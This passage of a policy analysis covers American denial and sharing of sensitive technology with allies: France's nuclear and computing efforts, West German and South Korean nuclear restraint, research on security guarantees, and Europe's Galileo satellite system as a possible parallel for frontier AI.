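France also kept buying American computers. In 1969 it had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States, and the American company Control Data had supplied 32 of its computers. The government had hoped CII would succeed commercially, but *Plan Calcul* (2022) shows that the state became the company's funder, entrepreneur and customer. In the mid-1970s the government merged CII's main computer business with Bull, which was by then linked to the American company Honeywell. The refusal had helped to start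 a costly effort to make France independent in computing, which never supplied what the weapons designers needed.

### Krige's alternative to denial

The historian John Krige has studied a gentler American approach of sharing civilian technology in the hope of steering allies away from building their own weapons. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey called it "positive disarmament". A state that put its money and best engineers into power reactors or satellite launchers would have less of both left for bombs and missiles. It would also depend on American supplies, and American scientists would learn about the state's technical abilities.

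*Roundtable 9-19* (Nuti, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2017) discusses two of Krige's main examples. In the 1950s Washington supported Euratom, a joint European body for nuclear energy, and hoped that sharing American uranium would tie its members to peaceful work. But the US Atomic Energy Commission feared that secrets would leak to France through Euratom, and the French government would not give up its freedom to make weapons. In the 1960s American officials considered helping a joint European project to launch satellites. They preferred to share liquid-fuel rocket technology because it is less useful for weapons than solid-fuel technology.

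France shows how hard it was to separate space work from missile work. In November 1965 it launched its first satellite on a rocket developed from test vehicles for its ballistic missiles. Its space programme shared engineers and technology with the missile programme rather than diverting them from it.

Alex Wellerstein, one of the reviewers, thinks Krige's cases mainly show the limits of the approach, since the Europeans understood what Washington was trying to do. Krige replies that it faltered mostly because American agencies were too afraid of leaks to cooperate with one another. He also rejects a simple choice between sharing and denial. Sharing makes a weapons programme less expensive, but denial leaves a state with less to lose politically by pursuing one, because it already receives no help.

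That argument fits France fairly well after 1964, when Washington had few benefits left to withdraw. It is harder to say whether civilian sharing would have worked earlier. By the time Euratom began in 1958, France had been working on weapons for more than three years.

Because the United States refused to help, it also had to learn about France's programme by other means. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2006) show that American intelligence agencies put significant effort into watching it until the mid-1970s.

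### Secret help in the 1970s

Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, secretly reversed the policy. *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* (Tertrais, 2011) identifies 1970 as the turning point. The public learned of the arrangement in 1989, when Richard Ullman of Princeton University described it in an article. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, Ullman thought the cooperation had almost certainly broken American law but had strengthened NATO's deterrent. The White House confirmed sharing some nuclear weapons information since 1972 but denied breaking the law.

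Some of the help was "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This could save a designer months of work without the Americans handing over a blueprint.

The programme grew under President Gerald Ford. In early 1975 the French asked for help that included warhead design and use of the American test site in Nevada. Kissinger told Ford in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that the requests went far beyond existing assistance. In *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* that June, Ford approved help with missile design, guidance, propellants and protection against nuclear effects, but excluded information that would help France build missiles whose warheads could each strike a different target.

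Officials found the limits awkward to keep. The Pentagon had already accepted samples of French warhead materials, hoping for permission to test them in Nevada. In 1975 two of Kissinger's aides proposed exposing the samples to an American nuclear explosion without telling the French. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt warned that an "overenthusiastic" Pentagon official might give the French the results anyway.

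The weapons division also tried again to buy an American supercomputer, this time a CDC 7600. Kissinger recommended an exception to the 1964 directive in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, and the sale went ahead. He argued that refusal might slow the French programme somewhat but would not stop it, and that the French could try to combine several weaker American machines they already had. He also argued that refusal might endanger France's growing military cooperation with the United States.

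Washington got less in return than some officials wanted. They suggested making the sale depend on France's signing the test ban treaty, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought France would never make such a large concession for one computer. AFP's *US secretly helped French nuclear program* (2011) reports that Kissinger also wanted to make the French "drool" and believe they could compete with Britain, which would weaken efforts at European unity. As with Britain in 1958, the United States gave France generous help only after France had built its own weapons.

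### What the refusal cost France

France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, eight and a half years after its first nuclear explosion. The same step took the United States seven years, Britain five and China less than three. The lack of a fast computer probably slowed the French, but China managed with much poorer equipment after losing Soviet help. French weapons scientists also lacked clear direction. One of them, Michel Carayol, found the key idea in early 1967, but his colleagues did not give it priority until a British official reportedly confirmed it that autumn.

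It is harder to tell how much of France's spending resulted from American refusal. France built a plant at Pierrelatte to enrich uranium for weapons, and the cost rose to several times the first estimate. In the second half of the 1960s, nuclear forces took roughly half of French spending on military equipment. American refusal accounted for only part of that, because France would have had to pay for submarines, bombers and bases in any case. As a rough comparison, France's missile had a shorter range than the Polaris missiles the United States supplied to Britain, and it went on patrol four years later.

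De Gaulle's determination mattered, but France could also afford its own deterrent more easily than Britain could. Lanoszka notes that the French economy grew about twice as fast as Britain's between 1950 and 1973. By 1965 France was converting dollars into gold and putting pressure on the American currency, so Washington had little economic leverage over it.

If the United States had offered France the terms it gave Britain, France would probably have had a hydrogen bomb sooner and a cheaper missile force, since the French accepted this kind of help when they could get it in the 1970s. The offer is unlikely to have prevented a French bomb. Britain kept its warheads even with those terms, and more sharing would not have resolved de Gaulle's doubts about what an American president would do in a war.

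An earlier American offer might have made the French force less independent. The last governments of the Fourth Republic hoped for American help and might have accepted a force closely tied to NATO, as Macmillan did, but de Gaulle was much less likely to accept one. The United States made its offer in 1963, five years after he took office, and left out the warhead designs Britain had received.

### Béryl and the French tests

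France's worst known nuclear test accident, Béryl, happened on 1 May 1962 at In Ekker, in the Algerian Sahara. It was France's second underground test. Engineers had placed the bomb inside a granite mountain, at the end of a tunnel with a spiral section. The shock was supposed to crush the tunnel shut before radioactive material could escape, but the tunnel did not close in time, and the blast drove molten rock, gas and dust out of the mountain.

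A cloud passed over the spectators, who included the armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer, and the research minister, Gaston Palewski. Many people fled in confusion. Nine soldiers at an isolated post each received about 600 millisieverts of radiation, roughly thirty times the usual annual limit for a radiation worker today. Nomads also lived in the area, but their doses are less certain.

France had little experience of underground testing, whereas the United States had done it since 1957. American advice on sealing tunnels might have helped, but experience did not rule out accidents. Six weeks after Béryl, an American tunnel test in Nevada called Des Moines also released a large radioactive cloud. Another Nevada test, Baneberry, did so in December 1970, after hundreds of American underground tests.

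The older nuclear powers had also taken greater risks in the open air. In 1954 the American test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That September the Soviet army exploded a bomb near Totskoye, in Russia, during an exercise with about 45,000 soldiers. Approximate totals for atmospheric testing put the French record in proportion:

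| Country | Atmospheric tests | Combined power, in megatons | Last atmospheric test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 220 | 247 | 1962 |
| United States | 200 | 154 | 1962 |
| France | 50 | 10 | 1974 |
| Britain | 21 | 8 | 1958 |

France's nuclear testing looks worse because it continued in the atmosphere after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned all but underground tests. France refused to join and moved its tests to French Polynesia, where it carried out 46 in the atmosphere between 1966 and 1974. In July 1974 the cloud from one of them rose less than planned and drifted over Tahiti, the most populated island.

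France's pursuit of independence partly explains why it kept testing in the atmosphere after Britain agreed to stop. Britain could stop more easily because it had been using the American test site in Nevada since 1962. France had no such arrangement and had not yet tested a hydrogen bomb, so signing the 1963 test ban treaty could have left it permanently behind. But the French already knew how to test small weapons underground, and de Gaulle had declined Kennedy's suggestion of help. His government chose an independent arsenal over the health of people downwind.

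Pressure from other countries did more than American technology to end the atmospheric tests. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and the court asked France to avoid tests that spread fallout on their territory while the case continued. France tested again that summer and the next. In 1974 it announced that it would move its tests underground, and it did so in 1975. American and French specialists met that July to discuss nuclear safety and underground testing, after France had begun testing underground.

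## West Germany and the wider record of allied restraint

Britain and France built nuclear weapons, but most American allies did not. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, counted 27 states under American protection during the Cold War and found that twelve of them explored or pursued a bomb. West Germany is the most instructive of the twelve. It had a strong economy, a Soviet army across its border and several hundred thousand American soldiers on its soil. It joined a secret weapons project in the 1950s but signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

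### The promise of 1954

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, and in return the Western powers that had occupied it since the war recognised its sovereignty. It joined NATO the next year. The promise left West Germany free to help make nuclear weapons in another country. The chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, later told President Kennedy that the promise was binding only as long as "circumstances remain unchanged".

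West German leaders feared both entrapment and abandonment. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons against the larger Soviet army, and much of the fighting would take place in Germany. In 1955 a NATO exercise called Carte Blanche simulated such a war, with more than five million West German casualties. Adenauer also worried that the Americans would leave. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Eisenhower's officials tried to dispel the story, but Adenauer wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". That autumn he predicted that American troops would be gone within four years.

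Adenauer was by then considering a nuclear programme. In October 1956 he moved his minister for atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, to the defence ministry, and by the end of 1957 West Germany was quietly working on nuclear weapons with France and Italy. De Gaulle cancelled the project in June 1958. West Germany did not start another, because a national programme would have been hard to hide and no neighbour was likely to join one.

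Lanoszka argues that the prospect of losing American troops drove Adenauer's interest more than the Soviet threat did. The timing fits, because relations between Bonn and Moscow had been improving until 1958. Status also mattered. A 1962 State Department report found that West German leaders would not accept an arrangement that ranked them below Britain and France. Lanoszka thinks they might have accepted a lower rank if they had trusted the American guarantee more.

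### American warheads and a fleet that never sailed

The United States stationed nuclear weapons in West Germany and trained West German forces to use them. The Americans kept custody of the warheads, as they did under Project E in Britain, so West Germany could take part in a nuclear war but could not decide whether to start one or stay out of it.

The United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 surface ships armed with Polaris missiles. NATO members would share the cost, crews of mixed nationality would sail the ships, and the United States would keep a veto over firing. American officials hoped a share in the fleet would satisfy West Germany. Kennedy had doubts, saying the Germans might lose interest once they realised "how little they were getting for their money".

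West Germany became the plan's only firm supporter. Britain wanted to keep its own force, and de Gaulle did not want Western Europe tied more closely to the United States. Poland and East Germany feared that the fleet would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union refused to accept any non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. Smaller allies thought the fleet cost too much for what it added. Supporting the fleet suggested that the West German government wanted nuclear weapons, but rejecting it would have suggested that the government wanted an arsenal of its own. Its ministers also exploited American fears by warning that the plan's failure would encourage German nationalists.

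China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, and a committee appointed by President Johnson recommended making non-proliferation a top priority and seeking Soviet help. Johnson's administration quietly dropped the fleet over the following months. NATO replaced it with the Nuclear Planning Group, where West Germany could discuss nuclear plans without owning any nuclear weapons. Miller (2016) observes in *Article Review 50*, a review of Gerzhoy's article, that abandoning the fleet weakened West Germany's confidence in American protection and revived its interest in nuclear weapons.

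### Did threats stop West Germany?

Gerzhoy argues that a security guarantee is not enough to stop an ally in a dangerous position from wanting a bomb, because the ally can never be sure the guarantee will last. The protector must also threaten to abandon the ally if it builds a bomb, and promise to stay if it does not. The threat works if the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces. On this account, the United States made West Germany give up its nuclear ambitions in this way.

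The main evidence is a conversation in February 1968. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told Rainer Barzel, an envoy of Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, that a West German bomb would "tear apart the Alliance" and that West Germany might well be destroyed. Miller finds Gerzhoy's case convincing. He points out that West Germany had a treaty guarantee, American troops and American nuclear weapons, so reassurance alone should have worked there if it could work anywhere.

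Lanoszka disagrees. By 1968 West German leaders had already decided against a national bomb, so Rostow was threatening to punish something they did not plan to do. Barzel left the threat out of his written summary for Kiesinger. Johnson's administration had also decided to rely on patience and persuasion. Kiesinger's government never signed the treaty, even though the United States and the Soviet Union made several concessions to win it over. Willy Brandt became chancellor in October 1969 and signed in November, 21 months after Rostow's warning. Lanoszka attributes the signature to this change of government. Brandt wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and signing helped him get them.

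The United States had trouble coercing West Germany even over money. Keeping troops there cost the United States $749 million in foreign exchange in 1962, because the troops spent dollars that West Germany could exchange for American gold. Washington wanted West Germany to offset this by buying American weapons, and in 1963 and 1964 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and others linked these purchases to the number of American troops. West Germany promised to pay but fell far behind. Partway through the first year of the 1964 agreement, it had paid only $267 million of the promised $1.14 billion, much less than Washington expected by then. A large withdrawal would have hurt the United States too, and it risked reviving West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons, which American officials wanted to end.

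Lanoszka's objections weaken the claim that a particular threat in 1968 changed West German policy, but they do not rule out a broader form of coercion. Adenauer and his successors knew how much they relied on American troops, and they could guess how the United States would react to a West German bomb without being told. Miller raises a problem for this explanation too, because allies who could foresee American pressure would not be expected to start weapons programmes. He tentatively answers that the United States had no reputation for punishing proliferation until the 1970s. If so, an unspoken threat would have been less effective in the 1950s.

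American protection probably made it tolerable for West Germany to go without a bomb, and its neighbours' hostility made building one unattractive. Threats may also have contributed, but they were not clearly decisive.

### South Korea and economic leverage

Lanoszka thinks a protector can generally best reverse an ally's nuclear plans by exploiting the ally's reliance on its trade and technology. Threatening to withdraw more troops only deepens the fear that led the ally to want a bomb. Economic pressure avoids that problem, but he finds that it had little effect on West Germany, which was becoming an economic power itself.

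South Korea was much more vulnerable because its nuclear programme was at an early stage and needed foreign equipment and finance. Between 1974 and 1976, the United States pressed it to stop its weapons work and ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When President Carter later planned to withdraw American ground troops, American officials again worried that South Korea might seek a bomb. At a meeting in 1977, a South Korean nuclear scientist asked for the same "nuclear umbrella" as Japan. The American ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a treaty with the United States and American nuclear weapons on its territory. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal, but South Korea went on breaking inspection rules into the early 1980s.

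The ambassador's confusion supports Lanoszka's claim that allies judge a guarantee by the soldiers they can see, because South Korea's protection had not changed on paper. The episode also shows that pressure can stop a programme for a time without removing the reason for it.

### Do guarantees reduce the demand for nuclear weapons?

Case studies cannot show how often protection works, so political scientists have compared many countries over several decades. Narang (2014) reviews their conflicting results in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*. Two of the best-known studies found that states with a defence pact with a nuclear power were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but not measurably less likely to pursue them. Other studies found that protected states were more likely to start a programme. Earlier researchers had mostly treated security guarantees as one factor among many, but Bleek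 and Lorber (2014) focused on them in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*. They combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concluded that guarantees significantly reduced proliferation. By Narang's account, they found this effect at every stage, from exploring the idea to acquiring a weapon.

Researchers often record a guarantee as either present or absent, although some are much firmer than others. Narang therefore compared 64 states that had defence pacts with nuclear powers between 1950 and 2001 with each other. He looked at whether each pact set precise conditions for giving help, whether it included economic cooperation, and how closely it integrated the two countries' armed forces. States with the highest level of military integration, which includes a joint command or shared bases, were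 about 20 per cent less likely to pursue nuclear weapons in a given year than states whose pacts had no such provisions. Precise conditions were associated with a reduction of about 13 per cent, and economic cooperation with a reduction of about 12 per cent.

These figures come from a preliminary draft with few controls. The result for military integration is the firmest of the three, while the one for precision is weak and could easily be due to chance. The sample also includes the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe. A state with Soviet troops on its soil may have avoided nuclear weapons because Moscow controlled it rather than because it felt safe. Britain and France both acquired nuclear weapons while in NATO, one of the most closely integrated alliances in the sample.

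Narang also reports that states with firmer pacts spent less on defence, by 16 per cent where the pact had precise conditions. That figure is doubtful, because his regression measures changes in the ratio of defence spending to national income, and a coefficient of 16 does not mean a 16 per cent cut.

Stationing nuclear weapons in an ally's country is a more visible commitment than a treaty, but it seems to do less than its supporters hope. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, writing for LSE (2014), identified 23 foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000 and found that host countries were no less likely to be attacked than other countries. They also found that governments deployed weapons abroad mainly to protect allies and extend their own military reach, and that preventing proliferation played little part. Sorg studied public opinion in host countries and found that deployments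 made citizens see less need for national defence but did not necessarily make them feel better protected.

### What allies say they would do

Surveys let researchers ask how an ally would react if it lost protection. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy officials and experts in sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for a national nuclear weapon from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support). They then rated it again for several imagined situations.

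| Situation | Average support |
|---|---|
| At present | 1.88 |
| Their country doubles its defence spending | 2.06 |
| The United States will defend them only if they spend more | 2.18 |
| The United States refuses to defend them or withdraws its troops | 2.35 |

Unconditional abandonment raised support for nuclear weapons the most, but respondents on average still opposed them. A threat that the ally could avoid by spending more had a smaller effect, which fits Gerzhoy's view that threats need not drive an ally towards a bomb if they come with a promise to stay. Nearly half the respondents named the alliance with the United States as the main reason their government was not seeking nuclear weapons.

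The sample was small and did not represent all European experts. Some respondents may also have exaggerated their interest in a bomb to discourage the United States from leaving. Reactions could be stronger elsewhere. In Victor Cha's 2024 survey of South Korean elites, 53 per cent opposed a national bomb, but a majority favoured one if a new American administration disparaged its allies and pulled back from them.

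### When a credible guarantee backfires

The evidence so far has mostly concerned allies' fear of abandonment, but allies may also fear being dragged into a war. Dan Reiter argues in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that this second fear may lead a threatened state to refuse some kinds of protection, such as foreign nuclear weapons on its soil. A more believable guarantee therefore may not always make an ally less interested in its own weapons.

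Sukin argues in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* that a protector that convinces everyone it will use nuclear weapons may also convince its ally that it will use them too soon. The ally would suffer most from the fighting nearby, while the protector might escalate to impress other allies or adversaries. The ally may then want stronger forces of its own, to depend less on the protector and have more influence over it. British ministers reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb in 1954.

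Sukin tested the idea on 1,233 people in Britain in April and May 2021. Most of them read that Russia had attacked a NATO member. Versions of the text differed on whether Russia had used nuclear weapons, whether the United States was likely to respond, and whether it would respond with nuclear or conventional bombs. Participants then said whether Britain should invest more in its own nuclear weapons. Support was 36 per cent among those told that an American nuclear response was likely, 33 per cent among those told that it was unlikely, and 30 per cent among those told that a conventional response was likely.

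The differences are small, and with roughly 250 people in each group, gaps of three or even six percentage points could easily arise by chance. The backfire effect was statistically significant only after Sukin adjusted for respondents' political and foreign-policy views. The experiment is better evidence that credible nuclear guarantees failed to reduce support for British weapons than that they increased it.

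Other answers make the proposed explanation more plausible. About half the respondents trusted the United States with nuclear weapons only a little or not at all, and 58 per cent expected it to use them someday. But Britain already had nuclear weapons, so the survey measured support for spending more on them, a much smaller step than building a first bomb. Sukin had earlier found a similar reaction in South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons. *East Asia’s Alliance Dilemma* (2024) also found signs of both fears in a June 2023 survey of the public in Australia, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

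### Does technical help spread the bomb?

Security guarantees mainly affect whether a state wants nuclear weapons, while technical help also affects whether it can build them. In 2009, Matthew Kroenig found that states that received the most sensitive kinds of help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states that did not. Such help includes weapon designs, weapons-grade material and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

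Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and concluded that even peaceful help raised the risk of a weapons programme, especially in states that faced military threats. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Christoph Bluth and colleagues challenged Fuhrmann in the journal *International Security* in 2010. They doubted that the correlation was causal, since a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to seek civilian technology. Most countries that received civilian help never tried to build a bomb. In the same exchange, Kroenig maintained that the danger came from sensitive help rather than civilian cooperation in general.

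Miller added another objection in 2017, finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes provide useful skills, but they also draw scrutiny from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. A country that relies on imported fuel and reactors also has more to lose if its suppliers impose sanctions.

West Germany fits Miller's argument well. It became far more able to build a bomb after the 1950s, but it did not build one. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years West German power stations could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. By 1976 the country had seven power reactors in operation, twelve more under construction, and the technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium.

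### Why the comparisons can mislead

Governments give guarantees and technology selectively, so the states that receive them differ from other states in ways that also affect proliferation. Suppose that a guarantee halves an ally's chance of seeking a bomb, and that the protector gives one only to allies in danger. Without a guarantee, those allies would have a 40 per cent chance of seeking a bomb, while safer allies have a 10 per cent chance. The guarantee lowers the endangered allies' chance to 20 per cent, which is still twice that of the safer allies. Someone who simply compared the two groups would therefore conclude that the guarantee had doubled the risk, even though it had halved it.

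This could explain why some researchers found more weapons programmes among protected states. It also weakens the finding that host countries were attacked as often as others, because nuclear powers tend to station weapons where an attack is most likely. But a protector's promises will look more effective than they are if it makes the firmest ones to allies that have already agreed not to build a bomb.

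With technology sharing, the bias probably exaggerates the danger when governments that secretly want weapons seek foreign help. It may hide some of the danger when suppliers refuse the customers they most suspect. Statistical controls can reduce these errors but not remove them, because nobody can measure a government's private intentions well enough. Survey experiments avoid the problem by assigning scenarios at random, but answering a questionnaire is very different from deciding to build a bomb.

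Military protection probably lowers an ally's demand for nuclear weapons, particularly when the protector's troops are present and seem likely to stay. The effect is moderate, and protection does little to dissuade an ally that wants a bomb for prestige or fears its protector's recklessness. Help with enrichment, plutonium or weapon design makes a bomb easier to build, whatever the recipient intends when it accepts. Ordinary civilian nuclear help is less dangerous, and it can restrain an ally as long as the ally depends on supplies it would lose by building a bomb.

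Both of these restraints may now be weakening for American allies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in June that allies were losing confidence in American security commitments, which made them more likely to seek nuclear weapons or the means to build them. It also judged that the United States was becoming less able to use sales of civilian nuclear technology to dissuade them.

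## Galileo: Europe's own satellite navigation despite free American service

The nuclear cases combined decisions about sharing technology with promises of military protection. Satellite navigation makes it easier to see the effect of revocable access alone, because most West European states were in NATO throughout. Anyone could use the American Global Positioning System (GPS) free of charge, but the European Union still spent billions of euros on a second system, Galileo.

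### How the United States could withhold GPS

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver works out its distance from a satellite by measuring how long the signal takes to arrive, and it needs four satellites to fix a position in three dimensions. The US Air Force ran the system until December 2019, when the newly created US Space Force took over. According to the U.S. State Department's *Media Note Explains U.S. Position on GPS-Galileo* (2002), civilians had used it free since 1983, and the US government published the signal's design so companies anywhere could make receivers.

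GPS satellites broadcast to everyone, so the United States could not cut off one user alone, but it could make the civilian signal worse. Under its Selective Availability policy, it limited civilian accuracy to about 100 metres worldwide and kept the precise signal for its armed forces. President Clinton's (2000) *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* ended the practice from midnight on 1 May, which improved civilian accuracy to between 10 and 20 metres.

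The United States kept the power to deny service. According to a White House fact sheet (2000), its armed forces could now degrade the signal in one region without affecting the rest of the world. In 2002 the State Department confirmed that the armed forces had plans to deny GPS to adversaries in areas of conflict, but said they had never used those plans, even during the wars in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan. In September 2007 the US government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature that degraded the signal worldwide, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website. By then Europe had been developing Galileo for years.

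### The offer Europe turned down

Europe first tried to share control of GPS. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) describes three rounds of talks with the United States in 1998. The Europeans wanted firm guarantees against disruption, a full role in controlling the system, and a chance for their companies to compete for all parts of the work. The Americans refused to share ownership or control, mainly for military reasons.

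The United States offered better terms of access instead. If Europe adopted GPS as the global standard, the United States would consider letting it help modernise the system and run its civilian side. Washington would also consider issuing a statement of intent to keep the signal free, stop degrading it, and give notice before any planned withdrawal. This was much less than a guarantee, because a statement of intent does not bind later presidents and notice of a planned withdrawal would not help in a sudden crisis.

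Japan accepted GPS as a global standard in a joint statement with the United States, though it later launched a small regional system to supplement it. In February 1999 the Commission recommended that Europe build a full system of its own. Clinton decided to end the degradation of civilian GPS signals fifteen months later, but the Europeans carried on. On 26 March 2002 EU ministers approved nearly $450 million for development, according to ENR's *New System Likely Following Vote* (2002).

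### Fear of denial or industrial ambition?

In *GPS versus Galileo*, Beidleman (2006) groups Europe's motives into better performance, independence and economic gain. Beidleman, a US Air Force officer, relied mostly on published European statements because EU officials did not respond to interview requests. Those statements were partly meant to win support for the project, so they are better evidence of which arguments appealed to Europeans than of how much each motive mattered.

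The complaints about GPS's performance were valid. It came with no guarantee of service and did not quickly warn users of faults. In 2000, malfunctions cut off the signal in parts of Oklahoma, Kansas and Nebraska for 18 minutes. Such an outage could endanger an aircraft landing in fog. The Americans planned to fix most of these weaknesses with new satellites, but would not start launching the most advanced ones until 2012.

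That delay gave European companies a commercial opportunity. They had about 15 per cent of the market for satellite navigation receivers in Europe and 5 per cent worldwide. If Galileo opened in 2008 as planned, it would have several years to establish itself before GPS caught up. The Commission expected the world market to reach €40 billion by 2005 and estimated that building Galileo would support 20,000 jobs.

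Europeans also remembered that in the 1970s the United States would not launch Symphonie, a European communications satellite, until it had assurances that the satellite would not compete commercially with Intelsat, the American-backed international operator. Europe then developed its own rocket, Ariane, which had nearly half the commercial launch market by the early 2000s. The episode gave Europeans a reason to distrust American suppliers and suggested that an independent European system could succeed commercially.

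The fear of losing GPS was partly about defence. A Commission spokesman compared GPS to a parent's car that one day will not be available. After the Kosovo war of 1999, several governments wanted to be able to fight without American help, and the Commission argued that without its own navigation system, Europe would be powerless in an operation Washington opposed. In an information note that Times Higher Education published as *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the Commission also complained that an American company would sell Europeans its encryption processors only as part of complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price.

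Governments disagreed about these military uses. France quietly favoured them, and President Jacques Chirac warned that Europeans would become American "vassals" without Galileo. Britain insisted that the system was civilian and saw no need for its most secure signal, the encrypted Public Regulated Service for governments.

How Europe paid for Galileo indicates its priorities better than the speeches do. In 1999 the Commission estimated the cost at between €2.2 billion and €2.95 billion up to 2008, and hoped private companies would take over most of the funding once the system was running. But it was hard to make money from a service the Americans gave away. The Commission even suggested a €20 levy on every satellite navigation receiver sold in the EU, including GPS receivers.

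By 2007, negotiations with a private consortium had broken down. The European Commission's *Galileo at a Cross-Road* (2007) told governments they had to make a political choice about how to proceed. They chose to pay for the whole system with public money. This would have been a good time to stop if they had mainly wanted a profitable business. Their decision suggests independence mattered a great deal, although they also wanted to protect aerospace jobs and avoid writing off what they had spent.

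France's Court of Auditors later put the cost of Galileo at about $11 billion up to 2020, according to ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget*. The original budget, which also covered a smaller European navigation project, was $5 billion. The auditors blamed technical setbacks and poor management. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, eight years late, and by then had lost most of its planned head start.

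Europe continued with Galileo despite better American terms, as one would expect if Europeans mainly wanted control and a share of the industry. But the test is imperfect, because Washington never offered to give up its power to deny the signal. A binding guarantee might have won over governments that cared mostly about reliable civilian service. It would have done little for France, or for anyone who wanted to use satellite navigation in a war the United States opposed.

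### The American objections and the 2004 agreement

The most serious American objection was that the US would be unable to jam Europe's planned Public Regulated Service without also jamming its own new military signal, the M-code, because the two would share frequencies. The US armed forces were preparing the M-code so that they could jam all other satellite navigation in a war zone and keep using their own.

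On 1 December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to several European defence ministers, warning that this would complicate NATO operations. Space Daily's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) reports that he asked them to raise the matter with their transport ministers, who were about to discuss Galileo. The Commission replied that it would encrypt the signal and restrict it to approved users. Beidleman points out that the overlap would also have given Europe some influence, because the United States might have had to consult Europe before jamming.

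In March 2002 the State Department added that it saw "no compelling need" for Galileo. A Commission spokesman replied that this was "a matter for Europe", as Geospatial World's *EU rejects U.S. criticism of satellite project* reports. American pressure may have helped Galileo's supporters, since ministers who had failed to agree in December approved the money in March. But EU leaders had already scheduled the decision for March, so the pressure may have made little difference.

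Once Washington saw that it could not stop Galileo, it tried to make the system compatible with GPS. The two sides reached an outline compromise in November 2003 and signed an agreement in Ireland on 26 June 2004. The *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2011) separates their secure signals. Both are centred on 1,575.42 megahertz, but the American military signal, M-code, has most of its energy about 10 megahertz to either side, and Europe's secure signal about 15 megahertz. Each can therefore be jammed with much less effect on the other. The two sides also agreed on a common design for their future open civilian signals, so that ordinary receivers could easily use both.

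The agreement still did not guarantee Europe access to GPS. Each side promised not to restrict its open service "except for reasons of national security", and either could end the agreement with a year's notice. Galileo gave Europe a system it could use if the United States invoked that exception.

### Britain's cancelled system

Britain soon had reason to worry about its access to Galileo. It had helped pay for the system as an EU member, and by the time it voted to leave in 2016, it wanted the secure service it had once thought unnecessary. Under EU law, countries outside the bloc could use that service only if they negotiated a special agreement. In 2018 the Commission said that Britain would lose full access on leaving, and that British companies could no longer compete for the most sensitive contracts.

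The British government announced it would explore a system of its own. It allocated £90 million to developing the proposals, according to *United Kingdom Global Navigation Satellite System*, an online encyclopedia article. On 24 September 2020 the UK government (2020) said it would consider a wider range of options. The Engineer's *Government to explore new options for UK sat nav* (2020) reported that the existing programme would finish at the end of the month, having produced outline plans for a conventional system. A successor programme studied ten other technical concepts over the following year. Britain launched no navigation satellites under either programme.

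Losing access had made Britain want an alternative, and British engineers had many of the necessary skills, since a British company had built the navigation equipment for many of Galileo's satellites. The main obstacle was cost. Estimates at the time for a full system ranged from £3 billion to £5 billion, which Britain would have had to pay alone, whereas EU members had shared the cost of Galileo.

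Britain also needed its own system less than the dispute suggested. It could still use the open signals of both GPS and Galileo, and its armed forces had access to the American military signal. The government could probably have found the money if it had considered the need urgent. Its decision shows that a government can sincerely want independence but decide it is not worth the price.

### Is this a good comparison for AI?

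Woodward and Rogoyski describe satellite navigation as a close parallel to frontier AI. They argue that the mere possibility of losing GPS led both allies and rivals to pay for systems of their own. China developed BeiDou, Russia restored its Soviet-era GLONASS network, and the Europeans created Galileo. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when one state controls a capability the whole world relies on, even its allies will duplicate it, because they can never fully trust its assurances.

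Fear of being denied GPS was only one of Europe's reasons for building Galileo. Europe also wanted jobs, better performance and a share of the market. Japan faced the same risk and adopted GPS. The Soviet Union started GLONASS during the Cold War, mainly to guide its bombers and missiles, so the unreliability of a civilian service does not explain why it built that system. Galileo also does not show that an ally would distrust a firm guarantee, because the United States never offered one.

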